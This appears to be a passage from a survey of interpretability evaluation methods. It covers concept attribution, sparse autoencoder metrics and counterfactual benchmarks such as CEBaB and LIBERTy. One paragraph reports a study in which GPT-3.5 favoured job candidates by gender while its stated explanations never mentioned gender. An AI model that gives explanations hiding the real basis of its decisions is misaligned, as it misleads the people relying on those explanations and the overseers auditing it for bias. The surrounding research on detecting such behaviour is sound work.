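On CUB, Aysel and colleagues found that the concept ranked most important was present in 49.3% of all pictures and 55.4% of correctly classified ones. For an American redstart with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". When they ranked concepts by value alone, without the weights, the top concept was present in 84.3% of pictures, so most of the mismatch arises in the final classifier.

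Part of it may come from the definition of importance. Adding the same number to a concept's weight for all 200 species raises every score equally, so predictions don't change, but it can move that concept to the top of the ranking. Ranking concepts by how much more they add to the predicted species' score than to the second-highest species' score would avoid this problem.

The concept location metric measures whether the model finds a concept in the right place. Aysel and colleagues weighted the network's activation maps by the CAV, kept the most active region of the image, and checked whether it contained the centre of the relevant body part. The table also gives the score that a randomly placed region of the same size would get.

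| Share of the picture kept | Expected by chance | Found for the most important concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8% | 13.3% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 33.4% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 59.0% |

The maps are thus only slightly better than chance, and even this advantage could come from favouring the bird over the background. For "grey leg", one map covered the whole body. Aysel and colleagues present their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is, and expect models trained on per-picture labels to do better. *CBM-Bench* measures localisation by the share of a concept's positive attribution that falls inside the region people marked. It also found consistently weak localisation in supervised CBMs, even when their concept accuracy was high.

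### Which activations signal a concept

A map can look wrong even when part of it is a reliable signal. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute an activation for each. They scored each patch by the dot product of its activation with a concept's direction. In one set of pictures, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the patches showing a concept scored higher than 98% of the patches without it. But most pictures with the concept had at least one of these high-scoring patches.

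Goldberg and colleagues therefore count a concept as present if any patch exceeds a high threshold. They compared this rule with averaging the patches and with asking the model directly, using a version of Meta's Llama that accepts images. The scores are F1 scores for detecting concepts in a picture.

| Pictures | Strongest patch | Average of patches | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
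| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Detection was usually best when only the top 5–10% of the patches showing the concept exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold included more patches that showed the concept, but also too many that didn't show it.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by how attention, the operation through which patches exchange information, can amplify differences. In an idealised case where attention reads and writes only the concept's direction, a patch with score $s_i$ gets the new score

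$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\gamma s_i s_m}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of writing and reading. Suppose both are 1, and a picture has 98 patches with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2. After one step, the scores are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the two highest levels has grown by 57%, but the gap between the lower two by only 13%, because the strongest patch pays the most attention to other strong patches. If the step is repeated many times, all the strong patches attend to the same extreme patch and their relative differences shrink again.

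As with Network Dissection's masks, such a high threshold keeps the IoU low, even if the direction detects the concept in every picture. The strongest patches may also help with localisation. Goldberg and colleagues tried explaining a picture's strongest patches instead of the general concept direction. On COCO, the patch-based maps matched the labelled regions at least as well as the direction-based maps with all nine attribution methods they tried.

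SAE latents were an exception, with detection about equally good over a wide range of thresholds. Goldberg and colleagues suspect this is because SAE training already removes many weak activations.

### Birds with one substituted attribute

A concept model can correctly label a blue jay's crown as blue in an ordinary photograph either because it recognises the crown's colour or because it recognises the species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these explanations with pictures of birds that have one unusual attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

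When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures together, one of the jay and one of a bird for which a yellow crown is easy to draw. Both start from the same random noise, which the generator removes step by step. In the early steps, the method averages the two noise predictions wherever they are similar. In later steps, it processes the pictures separately, and at the end it keeps only the jay. After automatic and human checks, the benchmark contained 38,400 pictures, with 33 species, 32 substituted attributes and 768 combinations of the two.

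The CBM evaluation uses the 17 attributes that are also among the usual 112. The table shows how often, in percent, a model detected the new attribute, how often it correctly treated the old one as absent, and the average of the two.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute absent | Average | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, parts trained separately | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46 | 96.7 |
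| CBM, trained jointly | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44 | 96.9 |
| One network per concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 50 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues note that every model did worse than a coin toss at detecting the new attribute, but that comparison penalises models that rarely predict any attribute. The average is fairer, because a model that guesses "present" at any fixed rate gets 50%. By this measure, the CEM is clearly better than guessing and the two ordinary CBMs are slightly worse. These two CBMs also predicted the old attribute in almost half the pictures, as one would expect if they inferred it from the species.

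Labels that are identical for a whole species encourage this shortcut, but they are not the only cause. CBMs trained on the annotators' labels for individual pictures detected the new attribute only 33% of the time with separate training and 27% with joint training. When CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute from a group, the best of them picked the new attribute in 46.8% of pictures, compared with 9.3% by chance and 92.4% for people. These models also chose the old attribute two to three times as often as they would by chance.

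Some of the drop from CUB may be due to the pictures being generated. Bader and colleagues compare generated pictures of altered birds with real photographs, so unaltered generated birds would be a useful control. Networks can still recognise species in generated pictures, however. Bader and colleagues chose these 33 species because an existing classifier recognised every unaltered test picture that the generator made of them.

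### Matching latents to attributes

A CBM has a named output for each concept, but an SAE's latents are unnamed, so researchers have to find the latents that represent an attribute before they can test whether those latents respond to edits of it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this using the labels on the original photographs. They count a latent as firing whenever its value is above zero, and compare the photographs on which it fires with those labelled with the attribute.

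The simplest method chooses the latent with the highest F1 for each attribute. It fails if the SAE has split the attribute, for example into one latent for sparrows' striped breasts and another for warblers'. Each would have low recall, although together they might cover every striped breast. Choosing the three latents with the highest individual scores doesn't solve the problem, because they may all fire on the same pictures.

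Klotz and colleagues instead build a group step by step, with a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Select the latent whose firing best matches the labels, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.
2. Remove the pictures on which it fires from the set still to be explained.
3. Select the latent that best matches the remaining pictures and join it to the group with OR, so that the group fires if any member fires.
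4. Repeat until the group's F1 on the original labels stops improving or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

For example, suppose pictures 1 to 10 show a striped breast and there are three latents:

| Latent | Fires on pictures | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 0.75 |
| B | 1–5 | 0.67 |
| C | 7–9 and 11 | 0.43 |

The two best individual latents are A and B, but B adds nothing to A, so their joint F1 is still 0.75. The procedure selects A first, which leaves pictures 7 to 10. C matches these best, and A OR C fires on nine of the ten striped breasts and one other picture, for an F1 of 0.90. Neither B nor C can improve the result, so the procedure stops.

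In the experiments, groups of latents chosen step by step consistently matched the labels better than single latents. Larger groups chosen this way also scored much higher than groups made by taking the highest-scoring latents. With ten latents per attribute, a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents scored 0.34 on COCO with the step-by-step procedure and 0.08 with the highest-scoring latents, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE.

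Joining latents with OR can repair some kinds of splitting but not others. It can combine an "animal" latent with the "dog" latent that has absorbed some of its cases. But Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a "striped belly", which the SAE splits into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. Joining these with OR gives a group that also fires on striped wings and plain bellies. Representing a striped belly would require AND, which the formulas of Mu and Andreas allow but this procedure does not.

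A group can also match the labels for the wrong reason. One latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, one of which contained no visible ball.

### Responses to an edit

Klotz and colleagues needed two versions of the same photograph to test whether matched latents respond to the attribute itself. SUB doesn't provide these, because its altered and ordinary birds are different individuals. For synCUB, they gave an image editor a bird photograph and a reference picture showing the desired attribute, and asked it to change only that attribute. For synCOCO, they removed one kind of object from everyday scenes, such as all the umbrellas. They didn't add objects, because the result can look unnatural, as with a car in a dining room. The collections contain 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

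The perturbation score, TAPAScore, measures whether latents switch on and off as they should. Let $I$ be the group matched to an attribute, and let $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires before and after the edit, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The average change over $P$ pairs is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Big(\max_{i\in I}\hat z_i^{(p)}-\max_{i\in I}z_i^{(p)}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

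The maximum is 1 if any latent in the group fires, so it works as an OR. Suppose a solid breast becomes striped in 100 pairs. The group for "striped" switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is 0.55. The group for "solid" switches off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is −0.30. The score is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. A perfect score would be 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, which has no added attributes, so scores on the two collections are not directly comparable.

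Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on activations from two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. As a supervised reference, they trained a logistic regression probe for each attribute. On CUB with CLIP, the probes matched the labels much better than any kind of SAE did, so the activations contained attribute information that individual latents and small groups of latents did not capture.

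Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to edits. With TopK SAEs on CLIP activations of birds, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, whereas the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. In the COCO scenes, the matching score rose until about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off, while the perturbation score fell at larger sizes for three of the four kinds of SAE. Matryoshka SAEs, the fourth kind, kept improving up to 2,048 latents, though their scores were lower overall.

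One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries have more latents for particular species. Three latents for three red-breasted species could together match the label "red breast" well, but none of them would necessarily fire when an editor gives a jay a red breast. Overfitting may also contribute, because CUB is small and reconstruction error on test pictures rose with dictionary size for two kinds of SAE. But overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since reconstruction on COCO kept improving while the response to edits got worse.

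Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size depends on the network. With DINOv2, the decline was usually smaller, and on birds the Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes. Across SAEs, better matching went with better responses on synCUB, but on synCOCO the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A good match to labels is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing edits.

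The matching and perturbation scores were both clearly higher for trained SAEs than for an untrained SAE or random activations, a basic check that several older metrics failed. The perturbation score fell almost to zero for both controls. A monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the pictures that activate a latent, barely differed across the three conditions. Another metric, which measures how well the SAE preserves neighbourhoods among activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The monosemanticity comparison is somewhat unfair, because the score's designers intended it for single latents and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the whole SAE.

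A high perturbation score shows that the latents respond to an attribute in the picture, but not that CLIP or DINOv2 uses them for anything. The score also excludes the groups of latents matched to unedited attributes. Klotz and colleagues checked these separately and found that they switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but the synCUB rate suggests that many groups are not very selective, or that the edits changed more than intended.

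### Errors in the labels and the edits

For "orange upperparts", three of the four pictures that most strongly activated the matched latents lacked the label. The birds had orange underparts instead, so the latents apparently represented the colour and not its location. A wrong label can also make a good latent seem worse than it is. For "striped breast", one of the top pictures showed stripes but was labelled incorrectly. Because the perturbation score depends on the matching, such errors can also lead researchers to test the wrong latents on the edited pictures.

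How often annotators agree with species labels depends on which attributes are counted. Saralajew and colleagues found agreement on 82% of pairs, but this includes the many attributes that are clearly absent. Bader and colleagues checked 17 attributes, only in species labelled as having them, and found that the annotators agreed 57.5% of the time. For SUB's generated pictures, human reviewers rated the intended attribute as correct in 98.9% of cases, so generated pictures can have more reliable labels than photographs.

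Edits to photographs are harder to verify. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag doubtful edits and reviewed the flagged pairs by hand. To test this filter, they mixed flagged and unflagged synCUB pairs and reviewed them again without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. From the rate for unflagged pairs, they estimate that about 10% of the edits are faulty. The true rate may be higher, because the original review removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, which suggests it was more lenient than the second.

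If 10% of edits changed nothing, perfect latents would score at most 1.8 instead of 2. This would lower all SAEs' scores about equally and barely affect comparisons between them. Edits that change a second attribute are a more serious problem, because a latent for that attribute could be credited with responding to the first.

For synCOCO, people checked every pair in the final collection. They rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They also accepted 63% of the flagged pairs they reviewed, so automatic checks alone would have kept many failed edits and discarded many good ones.

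## Counterfactual texts with known causal effects

Researchers can also test whether a network uses a concept by changing that concept in the input, keeping the rest the same, and measuring how the output changes. They can instead edit the activations, as in the RAVEL benchmark, but anyone can read what changed in an edited text.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

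$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(C=0)]$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to "present" in every input, rather than selecting the inputs where it is already present. For a single text $x$, let $x'$ be the text as it would have been with the other value of the concept. The individual effect is $f(x')-f(x)$, which has one number for each class.

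### Confounding

When concepts tend to occur together, comparing texts that have a concept with texts that lack it can give a different answer from changing the concept within each text. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews outputs 1 if the food is good and 0 if it is bad, regardless of anything else in the review. Food is good in 90% of the reviews with good service and in 10% of those with bad service. The average output is therefore 0.9 for good service and 0.1 for bad service, which gives service an apparent effect of 0.8. Suppose we then write two versions of each review, one with good service and one with bad service, and leave the food unchanged. The classifier gives both versions the same output, so the true effect of service is 0, and the apparent effect is due to what statisticians call confounding.

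Goyal and colleagues showed that correlation between concepts can mislead TCAV. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars in pictures where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, which showed that it had learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. As with Nicolson and colleagues' red triangles, the CAV for "green" probably also contained a component for "vertical". Even a small component could produce a score of 1.0, because TCAV counts only the signs of the directional derivatives and ignores their size.

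The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts. It also fails for hierarchical concepts such as "dog" and "animal".

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark of this kind from natural text. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to edit them. Each edit was meant to make the review positive or negative about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), or to remove any opinion about it. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a "rude waiter", and the edit makes the waiter friendly. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of a text, and five rated the whole text from one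 to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended change.

Researchers can use these pairs to measure a concept's effect on any classifier's predictions. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict star ratings. When service went from bad to good, BERT's predictions rose by 1.42 stars on average, while the human ratings rose by only 0.98. A faithful explanation of BERT should report the larger effect, because it describes the classifier's predictions rather than the human ratings.

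Abraham and colleagues then used six explanation methods to predict the effect of each edit on BERT's probabilities for the five ratings. Their baseline uses another review in place of the edited text. To estimate the effect of better service, it finds a review with good service and the same labels for the other aspects, then subtracts BERT's output for the original review from its output for this other review. The table gives three distances between the predicted and measured effects, and lower is better. The cosine distance compares only the effects' directions, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and the L2 distance compares both.

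| Method | How it estimates the effect | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random predictions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Baseline | Uses another review with the desired labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Removes the concept's directions from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
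| CONEXP | Compares average outputs with and without the concept | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to lose the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Takes the derivative along a CAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

CONEXP, CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not beat the baseline on any measure. CONEXP makes the same comparison that gave service a false effect of 0.8 in the example above.

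TCAV failed on direction partly because Abraham and colleagues did not give it information about whether an aspect was getting better or worse. If a method gives the same output for both changes, although their true effects are opposite, its cosine distances average exactly 1. The result therefore shows that TCAV in this form cannot predict the effect of an edit, but it does not show that TCAV's directions are unrelated to the concepts.

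Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model write the edited review and used the classifier's response to it as the explanation. Averaged over five classifiers and the three distances, the error was 0.30 when ChatGPT wrote the edits after seeing a few examples, compared with 0.58 for Abraham and colleagues' baseline. Gat and colleagues also proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the right order if the classifier's average output on the approximations equals its average output under the true intervention. A language model's edits may not meet this condition.

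### A causal model that generates the texts

An edit that changes only one aspect of a text leaves out any effects the change would have had on the others. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) includes these effects by generating each text from a structural causal model. In this model, one equation per concept computes the concept's value from its causes and a random noise term. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses all the values.

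In Toker and colleagues' data on job applications, gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, certificates and other concepts. To create a counterfactual, they keep the noise terms of the original, set one concept to a new value, and recompute everything that depends on it. Suppose an applicant is a Hispanic woman aged 33 to 44. Gender ($G$) is coded 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and her race ($R$) and age ($A$) are both coded 1. The table shows the effect of changing her gender in the equations, with noise terms chosen for illustration and each result rounded to the nearest level.

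| Concept | Equation, with the noise term last | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education $E$ | $0.4(R+A+G)+0.5$ | 1.3, bachelor's | 1.7, master's |
| Experience $W$ | $0.5A+0.3E+0$ | 0.8, 6–10 years | 1.1, 6–10 years |
| Socioeconomic status $S$ | $0.45E+0.25A+0.25$ | 0.95, medium | 1.4, medium |
| Volunteering $V$ | $0.2E+0.3S-0.35$ | 0.15, no | 0.35, no |
| Certificates $C$ | $0.15(E+W)+0.1$ | 0.4, no | 0.55, yes |
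| Quality | $0.3(E+V+C+W)+0.4$ | 1.0, potential hire | 1.6, recommended |

The counterfactual applicant is a man with a master's degree and a certificate, and the correct label also changes. Gender does not appear in the equation for quality, so it affects quality only through education. Concepts that transmit an effect this way are called mediators.

GPT-4o also receives a persona, such as an applicant's motives and a family anecdote, and a template that sets the structure of the text. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the personas and derived many of the templates from real posts and personal statements. Toker and colleagues keep the persona and template the same in the counterfactual and switch off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words, because otherwise it might write an entirely different story the second time.

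| Data set | Text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A patient's post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | An applicant's personal statement | One of three levels of quality | 998 |

In the disease data, the causal direction is reversed. The disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the correct diagnosis, though it may change the classifier's prediction.

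### Which explanations match the effects

Toker and colleagues score explanations in two ways. The error distance is the average of the three distances used in CEBaB. Order-faithfulness, which builds on a criterion by Gat and colleagues, compares two changes to the same text. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their measured effects on the probability of one class, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the explanation's scores. The explanation is right about that class if

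$$\mathrm{sign}(e_1-e_2)=\mathrm{sign}(m_1-m_2)$$

For example, suppose more experience raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and a change of gender raises it by 0.05. Scores of 4 for experience and 1 for gender are in the right order, although neither is close to the measured effect. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons with the right order, so random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

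The table averages results over three classifiers trained on the data (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) and two general language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B). The matching methods search for existing texts that have the concept's new value and otherwise resemble the original.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by the activations of a DeBERTa model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
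| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by the activations of an untrained-for-the-task DeBERTa model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Text edited by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (LEACE, disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winner has an advantage on some of the classifiers, because one of them is also a DeBERTa model trained on the task. Its error was 0.16 on that classifier and 0.48 on GPT-4o. On Llama, its average error over the three data sets was 0.41, compared with 0.42 for matching by sentence similarity. On GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, Gemini's edits had the lowest error, at 0.43. The ranking is therefore much less certain for models that were not trained on the data.

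Toker and colleagues also tested whether methods correctly rank concepts by average importance. ConceptSHAP, using TCAV's directions, ordered fewer than half of the concept pairs correctly in each data set. Rankings based on Gemini's edits had 48% of pairs in the correct order on the disease data, so the edits evidently did not meet the condition in Gat and colleagues' proof.

Edits by a language model did well on CEBaB but badly here. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because language models edit texts much as people do, so their edits resemble CEBaB's references but do not follow the causal model. This is plausible for CVs, where Gemini would have to infer that a male applicant should also have a master's degree. But it cannot be the main reason on the disease data, where Gemini's edits had their highest error, at 0.67. Only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another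 symptom there, so changing any of the other five symptoms has no further effects that an edit could miss. Matching by concept values also holds all the other concepts fixed wherever it can, and it still did better. Part of the gap may come from averaging, since each matching estimate uses three texts. Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several texts reduced the error of every method they tested.

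The choice of prompt for Gemini made little difference. Toker and colleagues chose one that names the mediators and forbids changes to the concept's causes, and describe it as the best of four. On CVs, a prompt that simply lists all the concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54 versus 0.57), but it still did worse than matching by concept values.

### Sensitivity to gender and race

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs to measure how strongly each classifier reacts to a concept. For each pair, they add up the absolute changes in all class probabilities, then average the sums over the pairs. The true effect is the corresponding change in the correct label under the equations.

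| | Violence: department | Violence: race | Violence: gender | CV: education | CV: gender | CV: certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.23 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5, trained on the data | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Llama react weakly to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The results only partly support this. GPT-4o reacted to gender in CVs about as weakly as to certificates, which no developer would have tried to suppress. On violence, Llama reacted equally weakly to every concept, and GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was well above the true effect.

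The scores also combine a concept's own influence with that of its mediators. In the violence data, race and gender both affect a nurse's department, and GPT-4o's output depends strongly on the department, so its score of 0.72 for race may mostly reflect the department rather than race itself. Because the scores use absolute changes, which cannot cancel out, a classifier that ignored gender would still have a positive score if GPT-4o had worded the two texts differently.

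To isolate the effect of gender, researchers have to hold the other concepts fixed. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose candidate B, a woman, in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose B in only 30%. The model's explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

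### Human edits and generated counterfactuals

People's edits keep the language of real reviews, but they do not always change only the intended concept. One pair from *CEBaB* is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first is labeled as having bad ambiance and the second as expressing no opinion about it. The rating rises from one star to five, and the whole change counts as an effect of ambiance in the benchmark. Different people also edit the same review differently. In 176 cases, two people edited the same review with the same goal, and the ratings of their versions usually differed by no more than one star. Such a difference is small compared with the effect of changing food from bad to good (1.84 stars), but not compared with that of noise (0.72 stars).

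Toker and colleagues' counterfactuals are exact in the sense that they follow from the equations, the recorded noise and GPT-4o's fixed behaviour. But the equations are partly a matter of choice. If they did not make education depend on gender, the measured effect of gender on the same classifier would be different for the same kind of CV. Toker and colleagues reply that the causal model need not match the world, because an explanation only has to describe the classifier. This is a good defence of comparing methods within one data set, but not of treating the measured effect as a fixed property of the classifier.

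The texts also depend on how GPT-4o writes. In a published example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, as the equations require. But the man is named James and says he first trained as a registered nurse, while the woman is unnamed and says she trained as a practical nurse from the start. Neither difference follows from the causal model, yet both count towards the measured effect. GPT-4o can also leave out a concept. Human reviewers found 98% of the intended values in the nurse interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 85% in the CVs.

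Unwanted changes in wording are easier to correct for if they happen in every rewrite. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They rewrite each text twice, first to change the concept and then to change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.5 for correct spelling, and a negative text with typos scores 2. A positive rewrite that also fixes the typos scores 3.5, so comparing it with the original gives an effect of 1.5. Changing the sentiment back to negative leaves the spelling correct and gives a score of 2.5, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1.

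Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and add to the score independently of the concept. The method would therefore not help if a language model gave names only to male nurses.

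## Trained language models in which some variables are known

Counterfactual texts show how much a concept in the input changes a model's output, but not which activations carry the concept. For a few tasks, researchers can work out some of the variables that a trained language model must track, such as the positions of chess pieces during a game. They can then check whether an SAE finds those variables in the activations.

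### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small language models, one for Othello and one for chess, that predict the next move from the earlier moves. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model from 16 million games between people. Neither model received a description of the board, but 99.8% of the chess model's predictions are legal moves, and linear probes can read almost the entire board from either model's activations.

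A statement such as "there is a white knight on f3" is then a concept that is either true or false at each point in the game. Chess has 768 such concepts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours on 64 squares). The first score, coverage, takes the F1 of the single latent that best detects each concept $g$, and averages over the list $G$ of concepts:

$$\mathrm{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(\text{latent } i,\ g)$$

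The second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents per concept. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to list the latents that detect each concept with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any latent listed for that concept fired, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board. The table shows the best results.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
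|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction can be much higher than coverage if the latents are very specific. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the boards with a white knight on f3, and on no other boards. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is 0.40, but together they detect every such knight. Latents like these may represent common arrangements of several pieces, which is a reasonable way to describe chess, though the researchers' list describes it differently.

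The SAEs on random models reconstructed almost nothing, so the high scores depend on what the models learned. The random model's coverage of 0.27 on Othello is not very surprising, because many Othello concepts are often true. A latent that fired on every board would have an F1 of 0.40 for a concept that holds on a quarter of them. The gap between SAEs and probes is more informative, because the probes show that the activations contain the board in a simple linear form, yet the SAEs failed to extract all of it.

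The choice of concept labels could have distorted these scores. The latents usually represented the board relative to the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". If the pieces had been labeled white and black in all positions, good latents would have scored poorly. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only positions just before White's moves. Researchers still use the Othello model as a test bed, for example in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which is about detecting rule violations.

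### Supervised dictionaries for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses GPT-2 Small, a model of ordinary English. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the network that detect which name occurs twice and copy the other one to the output.

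Three variables describe such a sentence: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for the recipient "Mary" is the average activation over all sentences in which Mary is the recipient, minus the average $\bar a$ over all sentences. They then approximate an activation as

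$$\hat a=\bar a+u_{\text{recipient}}+u_{\text{giver}}+u_{\text{order}}$$

Subtracting the vector for Mary from an activation and adding the one for Anna should change the recipient from Mary to Anna. The reference edit replaces the whole activation with one from a sentence in which the recipient is Anna. The model gave the same answer after both edits in more than 80% of cases, for every variable and every part of the network that was edited. The supervised dictionary therefore contains directions that the network uses, and an SAE can be compared with it.

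An SAE might divide the information differently from the three variables, so the test doesn't require its latents to match them. Instead, a search procedure removes and adds the few latents that bring the activation closest to the target. With SAEs trained on sentences of this type, edits of two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. Edits with SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more latents, and some replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed.

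Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task sentences with directions frozen at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary task-specific SAEs but about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. Korznikov and colleagues later found, similarly, that SAEs with barely trained directions can score close to fully trained ones. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might have widened the gap.

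Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss a concept that matters. In one part of the network, the activations contain both the giver's and the recipient's names, and removing either affects the output about equally. Over a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned latents for many recipients but few givers. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer, which suggested that they were keeping the SAEs from learning the givers. When the researchers subtracted part of the recipients' vectors before training, the SAEs found more givers, and the number rose with the amount subtracted. They call this effect feature occlusion and reproduced it in toy models.

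### Circuits installed by training

The supervised dictionary relies on an account of GPT-2 that researchers inferred from experiments and that could be incomplete. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers to carry out a known algorithm in known places. An existing tool, Tracr, translates programs directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero and no features are in superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 ordinary transformers, 85 to imitate Tracr programs and one to imitate a simplified version of the name task.

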